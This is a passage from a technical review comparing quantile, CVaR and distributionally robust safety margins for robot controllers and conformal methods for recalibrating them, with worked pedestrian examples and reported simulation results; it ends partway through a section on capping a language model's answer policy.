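half the range of plausible means + 1.75 × the largest plausible standard deviation,

where 1.75 corresponds to CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes. The car looks up these ranges in a table computed in advance, so the planner only has to avoid a larger obstacle.

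Ham and Ahn tested the controller in the driving simulator CARLA with a network trained only on cars. The obstacle was a car in the familiar case and a motorcycle in the unfamiliar case, where the laser scanner was also at a different height than in training. Each method had 100 runs per case, and a run succeeded if the vehicle reached its destination without a collision.

| Safety constraint | Familiar: success | Unfamiliar: success | Unfamiliar: collisions | Unfamiliar: computing time |
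|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single position estimate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 306 ms |
| CVaR from five predictions | 93% | 72% | 28% | 230 ms |
| CVaR with a fixed Wasserstein radius | 29% | 65% | 2% | 1,168 ms |
| CVaR with the evidential set | 100% | 95% | 2% | 223 ms |

The fixed radius prevented most collisions with the motorcycle but often kept the car from reaching its destination, even when perception was good. The evidential set didn't have this problem, and it still let the car pass closer to the familiar obstacle. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Wasserstein balls in general, since Ham and Ahn tested only one radius and attribute part of the fixed-radius controller's failure to an approximation it uses.

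Its protection depends on the network detecting unfamiliar inputs, as it did with this motorcycle. The uncertainty scores that Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle tested on human activities barely detected unfamiliar ones, so a designer should check this for each network and type of obstacle. The 90% is also the network's own probability, which nobody calibrated against recorded errors, and the set contains only Gaussians. These tests used only stationary obstacles.

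### Conservatism and computing time

Critics of distributionally robust control object that it is slow and overcautious. It is slow when the planner includes the worst-case distribution in its optimisation. Cherenson and colleagues cite nonlinear versions that need hundreds of seconds per time step, and the tube MPC they ran for comparison took over seven seconds to compute a 0.05 s step. Methods that reduce the worst case to a threshold or an enlarged obstacle do not have this problem. DRS-gatekeeper added about 15 ms per step to the racing car's controller, and Ham and Ahn's planner was no slower than one that ignored uncertainty.

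How cautious a method is depends partly on the controller around the constraint. Tube MPC fixes in advance how the system will respond to disturbances, which restricts the plans it can find. Chen and Doerschel let the optimiser also choose the response to each earlier disturbance. In their analysis and simulations, their controller found a feasible plan from more starting states than tube MPC and kept the state closer to its target. The problem is still a quadratic program, but the number of variables grows with the square of the horizon. With two inputs, two disturbances and 20 steps, the responses add 760 variables.

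The radius also matters, though its effect in the vehicle test was gradual. When Cherenson and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.1, the time to the goal hardly changed, but at 0.5 the time rose from 7.5 to 10.1 s. The share of safe runs was 92% at the smallest radius and 96% at the others, a difference of one run.

The tolerance had a far stronger effect. At δ = 1%, the vehicle stayed under the backup policy and never reached its goal, because the test used too few simulations to approve any switching time, even with an ambiguity set of radius zero. With the settings in that test, a switching time could pass only if its bound was at most 0.50%, but 1,000 simulations without a failure give a bound of 0.85%. The filter would have needed about 1,700 simulations without a failure to approve a switching time.

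## The three forms compared on one example and in experiments

A quantile, a risk measure and an ambiguity set can each become a distance that a robot adds to its clearance, so a designer can compare the three forms in metres. Suppose the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions has an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 m:

P(error > t) = exp(−t/0.2).

The tolerance δ is 10%, and an error larger than the margin in any direction counts as a violation. Constraint tightening uses the 90% quantile as its margin, 0.2 · ln 10 = 0.46 m. The designer knows the error distribution exactly, so anything another form adds to 0.46 m is due to what that form protects against, not a shortage of data.

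### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR, the average of the worst fraction δ of losses, has a second formula called its dual form:

CVaR(Z) = max over w of E[w · Z], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/δ and E[w] = 1.

The weight w changes how likely each outcome is. With 1,000 recorded errors, each normally has a share of one thousandth. At δ = 10%, an imagined opponent may raise any error's share to as much as one hundredth, provided the shares still add up to one. The most damaging choice gives the 100 largest errors one hundredth each and the other 900 nothing, so the weighted average is the average of the worst 10%. For the exponential distribution, this average is the quantile plus the mean, or 0.66 m.

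*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* therefore interprets CVaR as a guard against every distribution in a set. This is correct for the average loss, but not for the frequency of violations. With a margin of 0.66 m, the average error stays within the margin under every permitted reweighting, but under the worst reweighting all errors exceed 0.46 m and 37% exceed 0.66 m. A designer who wants to keep violations below 10% under a changed distribution also needs an ambiguity set.

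With a type-1 Wasserstein ball, the opponent first moves the errors by r on average and then picks the worst tenth. Because only that tenth counts, the opponent moves only those errors, each by r/δ. A radius of 1 cm therefore adds 10 cm, for a margin of 0.76 m. A robust chance constraint with the same ball would need 0.70 m, and enforcing that constraint through CVaR adds the other 6 cm.

The type-2 distance averages squared movements, which penalizes long moves more heavily and reduces the addition to r/√δ. With the type-∞ distance, the addition is r. At δ = 1%, a radius of 1 cm therefore adds 1 m with the type-1 distance, 10 cm with type-2 and 1 cm with type-∞, so readers can't work out the margin from the radius without knowing which distance was used.

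*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* also combines the two kinds of caution in one rule, which minimises the worst CVaR over a credal set. The CVaR level δ controls caution about bad luck, and the size of the set controls caution about a wrong distribution. If the set shrinks to a single distribution, the rule minimises ordinary CVaR. If δ is 1, it minimises the worst average loss over the set, and as δ approaches zero, it depends only on the worst outcome that is plausible under the set.

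### A fixed margin for linear systems

Disturbances accumulate in a moving system, so a planner might seem to need a new worst-case distribution at every step. For linear systems, the designer can do this work before deployment. Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, allow every disturbance distribution whose mean and covariance are close to nominal values. They measure closeness by the Gelbrich distance, which in one dimension is

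√((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. The set places no limit on the distribution's shape, so it includes distributions with long tails.

As in tube MPC, the error between the true state and the nominal path z follows e(t+1) = M e(t) + w(t), where M describes the system with feedback and w is the disturbance. For a constraint a·x ≤ b, such as a wall, the nominal path has to satisfy

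a·z ≤ b − √((1 − δ)/δ) · √(aᵀΣₜa) − (rₜ/√δ) · ‖a‖.

The terms are:

- b, the original limit.
- √(aᵀΣₜa), the nominal standard deviation of the accumulated error towards the wall. The covariance Σₜ starts at zero and follows Σₜ₊₁ = MΣₜMᵀ + Σ_w, where Σ_w is the nominal covariance of one disturbance.
- √((1 − δ)/δ), the number of standard deviations needed for the worst possible shape. It is 3 at δ = 10% and 2 at δ = 20%.
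- rₜ, the radius of the set for the accumulated error. If r_w is the radius for one disturbance, rₜ = r_w · (1 + ‖M‖ + … + ‖Mᵗ⁻¹‖).
- 1/√δ, which appears because the opponent can concentrate the whole change in the tail.
- ‖a‖, the length of the constraint's direction vector, which is 1 if a has unit length.

None of these terms depends on what happens during the run. The online problem is the same quadratic program as without robustness, and took about 1.4 ms per step in the tests. The nominal disturbance has a mean of zero here; a nonzero mean would add a term. For the pedestrian, the margin with a radius of zero is 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.80 m, which covers every distribution with the same mean and variance.

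Sun and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that flew into the corner between a wall and the floor while a steady wind pushed it towards both. They required the worst-case CVaR of each constraint to be at most zero at δ = 20%. The table gives results from 2,000 flights with heavy-tailed disturbances whose mean and covariance lay on the edge of the Gelbrich set.

| Basis of the margin | Highest violation frequency | Extra control cost |
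|---|---|---|
| Nominal mean and covariance | 14% | – |
| Nominal mean, larger covariance | 9.2% | 0.7% |
| True mean and covariance | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Type-2 Wasserstein ball | 1.2% | 14.6% |
| Gelbrich set | 0.45% | 17.4% |

Even the nominal margin met a 20% chance constraint here, but it failed the stricter CVaR constraint because the worst fifth of positions lay on average about 1 cm beyond the wall. The Gelbrich margin at the wall was 0.45 m instead of 0.10 m. Most of that difference arose because the bound on the radius grew as disturbances accumulated, reaching 27 times its value for one disturbance.

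The controller given the true mean and covariance met the CVaR limit with about 1% extra cost. Measuring a steady wind would therefore have added far less cost than protecting against every wind in the set. Inflating the covariance alone was not enough, because the wind mainly changed the mean. The guarantee also requires disturbances to be independent over time, which excludes gusts lasting several steps. The designer must also supply the radius.

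A fixed margin cannot adapt to a disturbance that depends on the system's state. Wu and Ning (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Mixture of Gaussian Processes*, compute the margin online from a model that predicts a mean and variance for each of several kinds of disturbance at the current state. They prove that the robust CVaR constraint is exactly equivalent to tightening the original constraint by a margin, which they find by solving a small convex program at each step. This margin covers only the next state. For later states, the controller uses a worst-case tube, which requires a known bound on the disturbance.

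Zheng, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control*, penalise the expected violation under the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball instead of setting a margin. The penalty pushes the plan further from a constraint when the disturbances look more dangerous, and it ensures that the state constraints never make the planning problem infeasible. But it does not enforce a chosen tolerance δ, for the same reason that a CVaR penalty does not.

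### Raising the level or adding to the value

In practice the designer has n recorded errors instead of a known distribution. Conformal prediction raises the quantile's level, so it uses a higher-ranked error. Wasserstein robustness with the type-∞ distance keeps the level and adds a fixed distance to the quantile's value. Long and colleagues relate the two through f, the density of the errors at the quantile. Raising the level by a small amount ε raises the quantile's value by about ε/f.

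For the pedestrian, the density of recorded errors at the 90% quantile is 0.5 per metre, so raising the level by one percentage point adds about 2 cm. At the 99% quantile the density is ten times lower, and raising the level by half a percentage point adds 14 cm. Raising the level therefore overshoots where recorded errors are sparse, as with heavy tails and small tolerances, whereas a fixed addition overshoots where errors are dense or the score has an upper limit.

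Long and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from several distributions, with δ = 10% and a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration set. The conformal threshold from the Hoeffding rule was on average 22% above the true quantile for an exponential distribution and 4% above it for a uniform one. Thresholds with a tuned addition were 8% and 3% too high, respectively. For the pedestrian, the exponential percentages would give a threshold of 0.56 m with the Hoeffding rule and 0.50 m with the tuned addition, compared with the true 0.46 m.

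Most of that gap comes from the crude Hoeffding rule, not from conformal prediction itself. The exact rule would use the 916th smallest of the 1,000 errors, which is on average about 7% above the true quantile, or 0.49 m. The exact rule needs no tuning, whereas Long and colleagues chose the size of the addition separately for each distribution.

An addition with a guarantee is larger. For scores between two fixed limits, Long and colleagues use the radius

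r = (1/m) · √(ln(2/β)/(2n)),

where β is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set and m is the lowest density anywhere between the limits. Conformal prediction depends on the density only near the quantile, so its correction is smaller for large n, even with the Hoeffding rule. For an exponential distribution, m is zero and the formula gives no finite radius.

The fixed addition had the same problem with a language model's answers to four-option questions as with the corrupted photographs, because the score was again bounded. Adding just 0.003 to the threshold produced sets containing all four answers in 16% of trials, which never happened with the conformal corrections. For predictions of vehicle positions six seconds ahead, where the score is a distance, adding 3 m gave a radius of 26.9 m, close to the 26.8 m from the Hoeffding rule.

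Long and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction should be the default when deployment matches the calibration data. They prefer the fixed addition when there are too few cases for a finite conformal threshold, or when the guarantee has to cover a whole ambiguity set. With ten recorded errors, for example, even the exact rule has no finite threshold at these settings, while a tuned addition has one but no guarantee.

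### Five margins after a shift

The Lévy–Prokhorov set uses both corrections. If up to 5% of errors may change in any way and the others by at most 0.1 m, the designer adds 0.1 m to the 95% quantile of 0.60 m, giving a margin of 0.70 m.

Suppose pedestrians become less predictable and the mean error rises from 0.2 m to 0.3 m, while the distribution stays exponential. The last column gives the margin each form would need if its set were just large enough to contain the new distribution.

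| Form | Margin | Violations before | Violations after | Margin that covers the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% quantile | 0.46 m | 10% | 21.5% | – |
| CVaR | 0.66 m | 3.7% | 11.1% | – |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, 0.1 m and 5% | 0.70 m | 3.0% | 9.7% | 0.72 m |
| Worst-case CVaR, type-1 radius 0.01 m | 0.76 m | 2.2% | 7.9% | 1.66 m |
| Same mean and variance | 0.80 m | 1.8% | 6.9% | 1.25 m |

The 90% quantile of the new errors is 0.69 m, so any margin above that meets the 10% tolerance. All three robust margins meet it, although none of their sets contains the new distribution. The shift is 0.1 m in type-1 Wasserstein distance, ten times the chosen radius. The 0.76 m margin was still sufficient because this shift spread the extra distance over all errors, while the worst distribution in the ball concentrates it on the largest ones. A ball just large enough to contain the new distribution would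 add 0.1/0.1 = 1 m to the CVaR, for a margin of 1.66 m.

The mean-and-variance set misses the shift because both the mean and the variance changed. A Gelbrich set with a radius of 0.14 m would contain the shift, but the margin would rise to 1.25 m. The Lévy–Prokhorov set comes closest to containing it. That set would have to let about 5.5% of errors move by more than 0.1 m, instead of 5%, which would raise its margin by only 2 cm. This efficiency depends on choosing the percentage and the distance well, which is easy here only because the shift is known.

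In the earlier example of a person walking down the middle of a corridor 3 m wide, the robot could pass with an extra clearance of up to 0.6 m. Of the five margins, only the 90% quantile is small enough, and its violation rate after the shift is 21.5%. The other four would make the robot wait, even before the shift.

The order of the margins depends on the chosen radii. With a type-1 radius of 1 mm, the worst-case CVaR would be 0.67 m, below the Lévy–Prokhorov margin. The example also doesn't show the main advantage of CVaR, which depends on tails having different shapes. With an exponential distribution, the average excess is the same for every margin, so a larger margin makes violations rarer but not milder on average.

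### Adaptive calibration and CVaR in a navigation test

In *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation*, Suganda and Hu (2026) tested constraint tightening and CVaR separately and together. They simulated a robot that had to cross a workspace full of moving obstacles. Its basic safety layer was a barrier function filter that uses each obstacle's distance and relative velocity.

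They added two components to this filter. The first tightened the filter's constraint by error radii for predicted position and velocity, which came from adaptive conformal inference, a method that widens the error estimate after misses. The second constrained the CVaR of the next safety margin, using the smallest tail fraction between 5% and 30% that left at least one permitted input.

In one setting, the error distribution changed as the robot advanced past 12 obstacles. The errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 m at first, but later up to 15% of them came from a heavier-tailed distribution, capped at 0.75 m. The other setting had a dense crowd of 30 obstacles, and the error distribution did not change in this way. Each filter had 100 runs per setting, and runs that neither succeeded nor ended in a collision timed out.

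| Filter | Changing errors: success | Changing errors: collisions | Dense crowd: success | Dense crowd: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain barrier filter | 3% | 97% | 19% | 81% |
| CVaR alone | 4% | 96% | 76% | 24% |
| Adaptive conformal tightening alone | 58% | 37% | 71% | 20% |
| Both | 79% | 12% | 96% | 4% |

CVaR alone helped a great deal in the crowd but made no measurable difference when the errors changed. Suganda and Hu conclude that adapting the risk level cannot compensate for a wrong error distribution. This agrees with the pedestrian example, where CVaR added some distance but was not designed to protect against a shift. In the crowd, CVaR also corrected the robot's commands much less than conformal tightening did (0.11 on average, compared with 0.47). Their success rates there, 76% and 71%, are too close to rank the two methods after 100 runs each.

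The explanation for the failure of CVaR may be incomplete. The full system draws its CVaR samples from a window of recent errors, and the paper does not specify whether the version with CVaR alone did the same. If it did, those samples would also have reflected the change. With only 16 samples and a tail fraction of 5%, the estimate depends entirely on the worst sample.

Suganda and Hu's complete system, CERT-Replan, also computes the CVaR of future violations along the current plan and switches to another plan when this risk exceeds a budget. With changing errors, it succeeded in 86% of runs and collided in 2%. Replanning at fixed intervals succeeded in 81% and collided in 9%, with almost the same number of replans, so their timing probably mattered.

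The sum of these risks is also an upper bound on the probability of a serious violation during the plan. But in a sensitivity test with a longer planning horizon, the sum averaged between 34 and 40. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so in that test the sum could only be used to compare plans.

Another sensitivity test raises doubts about how stable the main result is. It used the same planning horizon as the main test and twice as many CVaR samples, but only four of ten runs succeeded and four ended in collisions. The paper does not explain the difference, though the scenario may have been harder.

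The obstacles also avoided each other but not the robot, so changing the robot's plan could not affect how they moved. In ten runs per method on a real robot with simulated obstacles, CERT-Replan succeeded nine times and the filter with both components succeeded six times. None of the filters used an ambiguity set, so the study does not show whether such a set would have replaced the online calibration.

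### Which form suits which aim

Even a perfect experiment would not settle which form to use, because designers have different aims. Kiyani and colleagues analyse a decision maker who wants a guarantee for each decision. For an input x, this person chooses an action a(x) and states a certificate v(x), a utility that the action should reach. The problem is to

maximise E[v(X)] subject to P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ v(X)) ≥ 1 − δ,

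where u is the utility and Y the outcome. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this decision maker loses nothing by using a prediction set instead of the full distribution, provided the set is well designed.

The proof is short. Take the best possible policy and collect, for each x, the outcomes for which its action reaches the certificate:

C(x) = { y : u(a(x), y) ≥ v(x) }.

The constraint means that C contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − δ, so C is a valid prediction set. The action a(x) reaches at least v(x) for every outcome in C. Choosing the action with the best worst case over C is therefore at least as good as the original policy. Conversely, the best worst-case utility over any set with this coverage is a valid certificate. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives the corresponding result for a single observation.

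Constraint tightening with a prediction set is in a sense a distributionally robust method, because the worst-case rule is also best when only the coverage is known and δ is below 50%. The ambiguity set contains every distribution that gives the prediction set a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The sets that are best for decisions differ from ordinary conformal sets, because they distribute coverage unevenly. For each x and each coverage t, let θ(x, t) be the highest utility that some action reaches with probability t. The optimal t maximises

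θ(x, t) + c · t,

where c is a reward for coverage. It is the same for all inputs and makes the average coverage 1 − δ. Kiyani and colleagues estimate θ from a model's predicted probabilities and set c on calibration data. If the cases are exchangeable, the coverage guarantee holds even when those probabilities are wrong.

This efficiency can be dangerous in a safety layer, because the rule lowers coverage where high coverage would reduce utility the most. Suppose half of a robot's encounters are in open halls, where high coverage hardly slows it down, and half are in crowds, where high coverage forces it to stop. At δ = 10%, the rule might set coverage at 99% in the halls and 81% in the crowds, and 19 of every 20 misses would then happen in crowds. Kiyani and colleagues note that their results extend to separate coverage requirements for predefined groups, which a safety layer would need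 here.

A decision maker who cares about average utility needs calibrated probabilities instead. Full calibration is demanding, but *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that a weaker property, decision calibration, is enough for acting on the forecast as if it were correct. Decision calibration requires forecasts to be right on average across the cases where they lead to the same action. A layer that only approves or blocks commands would have just two such groups of cases to check. If the forecasts are partially calibrated in some other way, the best action is the one that maximizes expected utility under the worst distribution consistent with that calibration.

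If this decision maker has only a prediction set, they must also account for larger losses from outcomes outside the set, as in the earlier example from *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*.

CVaR is the natural objective for someone who wants to limit the severity of bad outcomes. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) finds that minimising CVaR also produces a prediction set with coverage 1 − δ, containing the outcomes whose loss is below a threshold. That threshold is at least as high as the average threshold for a decision maker who only wants a certificate. But the set alone is not enough to choose the action, because CVaR depends on how large the losses above the threshold are.

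### Requirements, guarantees and costs

The table compares the main versions of the three forms. The margins are for the pedestrian with a mean error of 0.2 m and δ = 10%.

| Form | Needs | Guarantees | Ignores | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal quantile | Exchangeable cases: at least 9 for average coverage, 29 for the exact rule with β = 5% | Violation probability of at most δ for any error distribution | Size of violations; any shift | About 0.46 m; almost no computation online |
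| Adaptive conformal tightening | Prompt feedback on each prediction | Long-run miss rate close to δ under any shift, if the sets may grow without limit | Clustered misses; the first errors after a change | A margin that varies and may stop the robot |
| CVaR | A correct distribution, or many samples from its tail | Average loss in the worst fraction δ within the limit, and therefore the chance constraint | Errors in the distribution | 0.66 m; often sampling at every step |
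| Lévy–Prokhorov quantile | Limits on small changes and on the fraction of arbitrary ones, which must be below δ | Violation probability of at most δ for every shift within both limits | Size of violations; larger shifts | 0.70 m for limits of 0.1 m and 5% |
| Worst-case CVaR, type-1 Wasserstein ball | A radius that covers both sampling error and shift | The CVaR limit for every distribution in the ball | Distributions outside the ball | 0.76 m for a radius of 1 cm, plus 10 cm for each further centimetre |
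| Worst-case CVaR, Gelbrich set | Nominal mean and covariance, a radius, and, for a fixed margin over time, linear dynamics and independent disturbances | The CVaR limit for each constraint at each step, whatever the distribution's shape | Larger changes in mean or covariance; disturbances correlated over time | 0.80 m for a radius of zero, plus 3.2 cm for each centimetre of radius |

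## When the safety layer changes the data it was calibrated on

People react to robots, so once a robot uses a new margin, its prediction errors can differ from those the designer used to compute that margin. The margins compared so far do not account for this change.

Suppose a robot passes people in a corridor at a distance of 0.5 m while the designer records encounters. People only have room to walk straight on, and 90% of the prediction errors are below 0.3 m. The designer adds 0.3 m to the clearance. The robot now passes further away, some people use the extra room to cut in front of it, and the 90% quantile of the errors rises to 0.5 m. Raising the margin to 0.5 m would change the robot's path and people's reactions again.

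### Where the ranking argument breaks

Split conformal prediction requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. The calibration encounters come from the old policy, but the new encounter comes from a policy that the designer computed using the calibration scores. The new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among those scores. More data from the old policy would only estimate the old quantile more precisely. Fresh data from the new policy can be used to certify the current margin, but collecting it requires running the robot with that margin before it has been tested, and updating the margin again brings back the same problem. Lindemann and colleagues excluded this case by assuming that the robot does not change how pedestrians move.

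The same circularity can arise without people, when a filter's own commands determine how wrong its model is. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a conformal margin makes a safe system unsafe. The system is safe while its state x is at least zero. The true rate of change of x is −(1 + x)u, where u is the input, but the modelled rate is u. The calibration policy always applies u = −0.3, which in reality moves x away from the boundary, so every run is safe. The 90% quantile of the model error over two seconds is 1.34.

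A barrier function filter with this margin applies inputs of at least 0.84 when x is between 0 and 1. The model predicts that these inputs move the system away from the boundary, but they actually drive it across within 0.75 seconds from every starting point in that range. The model error in these runs is always above 2.5, so coverage falls from 90% to zero. The example is extreme, since the model has the direction of the input's effect backwards and one test with a positive input would reveal the mistake. But in such a system, a larger margin makes the filter apply a larger input in the wrong direction.

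### Updating the margin in small steps

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy and the margin change together, at a rate limited by a bound on people's reactions. In each round, the robot runs the same policy many times, and the designer calibrates the error radius on those runs before choosing the next policy.

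The main assumption is that small changes in the robot's behaviour cause limited changes in other people's. If no input changes by more than d, a pedestrian with the same intentions ends up at most b·d from where they would otherwise have been, at every moment of the run. The score is the largest distance between predicted and actual position during the run, so it also changes by at most b·d. If q is the calibrated quantile under the current policy, the next radius r′ has to satisfy

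r′ ≥ q + b · ‖π(r′) − π(r)‖,

where π(r) is the plan for radius r and the last factor is the largest difference between the inputs of the two plans. This is adversarially robust conformal prediction, a method for inputs that an adversary may alter by a limited amount. Here the policy update takes the adversary's place.

The new radius appears on both sides because the plan depends on it. A computer can search for the smallest solution by solving the planning problem for many candidate radii. A cheaper way is to assume that the plan changes by at most g for each metre of radius. The product κ = b·g then limits how many metres the errors can grow for each metre by which the radius changes. For κ < 1, the smallest safe radius is

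r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r,

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

For example, suppose pedestrians swerve less when the robot stays further away, and the 90% quantile of the prediction errors is 0.8 − 0.25r metres. The designer doesn't know this formula, only that κ is at most 0.3. The robot starts with a radius of 2 m, which gives a measured quantile of 0.30 m. If the designer adopted 0.30 m as the new radius, the robot would pass much closer and the quantile would rise to 0.73 m, more than twice the margin. The update rule gives a radius of 0.69 m instead, at which the quantile is 0.63 m. The next update gives 0.64 m, and the radius barely changes after that because it now equals the quantile it produces.

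For each update, the guarantee holds for all but a fraction β of calibration sets, provided the planner finds a plan. With β = 5% and 20 updates, the chance of drawing at least one set for which the guarantee fails could be as high as 100%. To keep that chance to 5% over the whole series, a designer has to use β = 0.25% for each update.

The radius settles if κ is below 1/3. Let e be its distance from the radius that reproduces itself, and let η be the sampling error in q. After one update,

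e′ ≤ (2κ/(1 − κ)) · e + |η|/(1 − κ),

and the first factor is below 1 exactly when κ < 1/3. Sampling errors of at most C then leave the radius within C/(1 − 3κ) of its target, which is 10C for κ = 0.3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the radius starts too large and sampling error is negligible, only the shrinking formula applies, and it multiplies the excess by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1.

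### Measured coverage and safety

In the first simulation of the 2025 paper, a car drove near a pedestrian who moved away from it, and the predictor was designed to ignore this reaction. Each round had 1,000 runs. With the update rule, the radius fell from its maximum to about 0.78 m, while coverage and safety stayed at the 90% target. When the designer instead adopted each new quantile directly, coverage dropped to near zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius had settled. This is probably because, as in the example above, a distant car hardly disturbs the pedestrian, so the first quantile is far too small for a car that passes close by. Two methods that never updated the quantile had radii of about 0.54 m, and their coverage was also near zero.

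In the second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 m to 3.8 m after one update and to about 1 m after five, with coverage above 90%, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal. However, all the compared methods were safe in 100% of runs, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other quadcopters having learned to avoid collisions themselves. The convergence theorem did not apply because the experiment used κ = 0.6, but the radius started from above and shrank, as the simpler argument predicts.

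The 2026 paper applies the same update rule to barrier functions and to control Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system approaches its target state. Here the radius bounds the error in the model's prediction of how fast the state changes. The first policy need not be safe, because the guarantee begins with the first update. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the robot's actual direction of travel deviated from the model near each obstacle. With κ = 0.3, the margin settled within about two rounds.

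| Margin | Runs with model error inside the margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | 99.8% | 100% |
| Latest quantile adopted directly | 87.2% | 100% |
| First quantile kept | 66.8% | 100% |

The target coverage was 90%. Much of the excess coverage in the first row comes from a Hoeffding correction for unlucky calibration sets. With 200 runs per round, it selects the 198th smallest error, while the exact rule would select the 188th. The second method used the same correction and still fell short of the target, so an unlucky sample does not fully explain the shortfall. Like the quadcopter experiment, this one supports the claim about coverage but cannot show a gain in safety.

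### The sensitivity constant

The constant b is the weak point of the method. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for b from how strongly each step of the motion depends on the previous one, and the value it gives can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

For their simulated car and pedestrian, the formula gives a b of about 190 if they always stay at least 0.8 m apart. This means a 1 m/s change in the car's velocity could move the pedestrian by 190 m, but the car can push the pedestrian at most 5 m off course during the five-second run. The car has to change its velocity by at least 0.2 m/s to shift its own position by 1 m in that time, so with this b, κ would be at least 38. The simulation must have used a far smaller κ, since its radius settled within a few rounds.

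A designer can instead estimate the constants from data by running the planner with many radii and taking the steepest change observed. Under suitable conditions, this gives an upper bound with a known limit on the probability that it is wrong, and the designer subtracts that limit from the confidence of the guarantee. But the runs have to include small radii, which the method is meant to avoid using until they are known to be safe. Running the planner in a simulator removes the danger but requires a good model of how people react.

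Some reactions also have no useful bound. If a car arrives a tenth of a second earlier, a pedestrian who would have crossed may wait at the kerb, and a few seconds later be metres from where they would otherwise have been.

### Capping the change in policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid the sensitivity constant by using something the designer knows exactly: the probability with which each policy chooses each action. The method starts from a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is already acceptable, and a new policy π that someone has optimised for performance. The policies might be two versions of a language model that answers medical questions. A cap c limits the ratio between their probabilities:

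π_c(a) is proportional to min(π(a), c · π₀(a)),

where a is an action, such as a complete answer. A very low cap gives back the safe policy and a very high one gives the new policy. The table shows a case with three possible answers.

| Answer | Safe policy | Cap of 2 | Cap of 10 | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 29% | 71% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 1% | 5% | 20% | 60% |

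The system enforces the cap by rejection sampling. It draws an answer from the new policy and keeps it with probability min(1, c · π₀(a)/π(a)). Otherwise, it draws again. With a cap of 2, it always keeps A and B but keeps C only one time in 30, so it needs about 2.4 draws per answer. It never has to compute the total that normalizes the capped probabilities, which would be impossible over all possible texts. When the cap is low, drawing from the safe policy is more efficient.

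To choose the cap, the designer reweights the recorded outcomes of earlier policies, as under covariate shift, but without having to estimate how the action probabilities changed. Each case has the weight wᵢ, its action's probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the policies that produced the data. With Lᵢ for the loss in case i, B for the largest possible loss and ε for the limit on the expected loss, a cap passes if

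(w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ + w_max · B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max) ≤ ε.

The new case, whose action and loss are still unknown, is given the largest possible weight, w_max. In the example, w_max is 4.8 for a cap of 2 and 20 for a cap of 10. With B = 1 and ε = 1%, these weights require about 470 and 1,980 records respectively, even if all the records are harmless. A new policy that departs further from the safe one requires more records collected under the safe policy.

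The search starts at the lowest cap and stops at the first one that fails. Picking the highest cap that passes would favour lucky estimates. A policy with a true violation rate of 12% has 10 or fewer violations in 100 test cases about a third of the time, so if 20 such policies were tested independently, at least one would almost certainly pass.

### Losses that can rise and fall

Ordinary conformal risk control requires that the loss in each case never fall as the setting becomes more aggressive. A cap on the policy cannot meet this condition in a useful way, because it changes only how often each action is taken, not the loss from that action. The frequency of a harmful answer can both rise and fall as the cap increases. If B is the only harmful answer in the table, the expected loss is 29% under the safe policy, 71% at a cap of 2, 60% at a cap of 10 and 30% under the new policy. With a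 limit of 35%, the search stops at a cap of about 0.19 and never reaches the new policy, even though that policy meets the limit.

Two other conditions replace monotonicity. To see why, suppose the designer knew all n + 1 cases but not which one was new, and chose the highest cap for which it and every lower cap passed. The expected loss would then be at most ε at that cap and at every fixed cap below it. The real procedure uses B for the unknown loss, so its cap is never higher than that one. But its cap also depends slightly on which case is new, so the procedure could tend to choose caps at which the new case does badly.

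Smoothness and stability limit the damage. Smoothness means that a small relative change in the cap causes at most an equally small relative change in any action's probability, and Prinster and colleagues prove that the capped policy always has this property. Stability means that exchanging one calibration case for another changes the chosen cap by only a small fraction s on average. The guarantee is then

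expected loss ≤ ε + max(ε, B − ε) · s.

With ε = 10%, B = 1 and s = 5%, the bound is 14.5%. The designer cannot enforce stability in the same way. If the estimated loss barely reaches the limit at one cap, a single case may determine whether the search stops there or continues to a cap many times higher.

The implementation also departs from the theorem. The exact weights take too long to compute after several rounds, so Prinster and colleagues treat all earlier policies as one mixture and use the largest weight in a sample as their estimate of w_max. This estimate can be too low.

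### Medical answers, active learning and sequence design

The medical experiment tests a related method for setting thresholds, but the policy does not change. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and a filter removed claims whose confidence score was below a threshold. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. That share can rise as the filter becomes stricter. For example, if an answer has three true claims and one false one, removing two true claims raises the false share from 25% to 50%.

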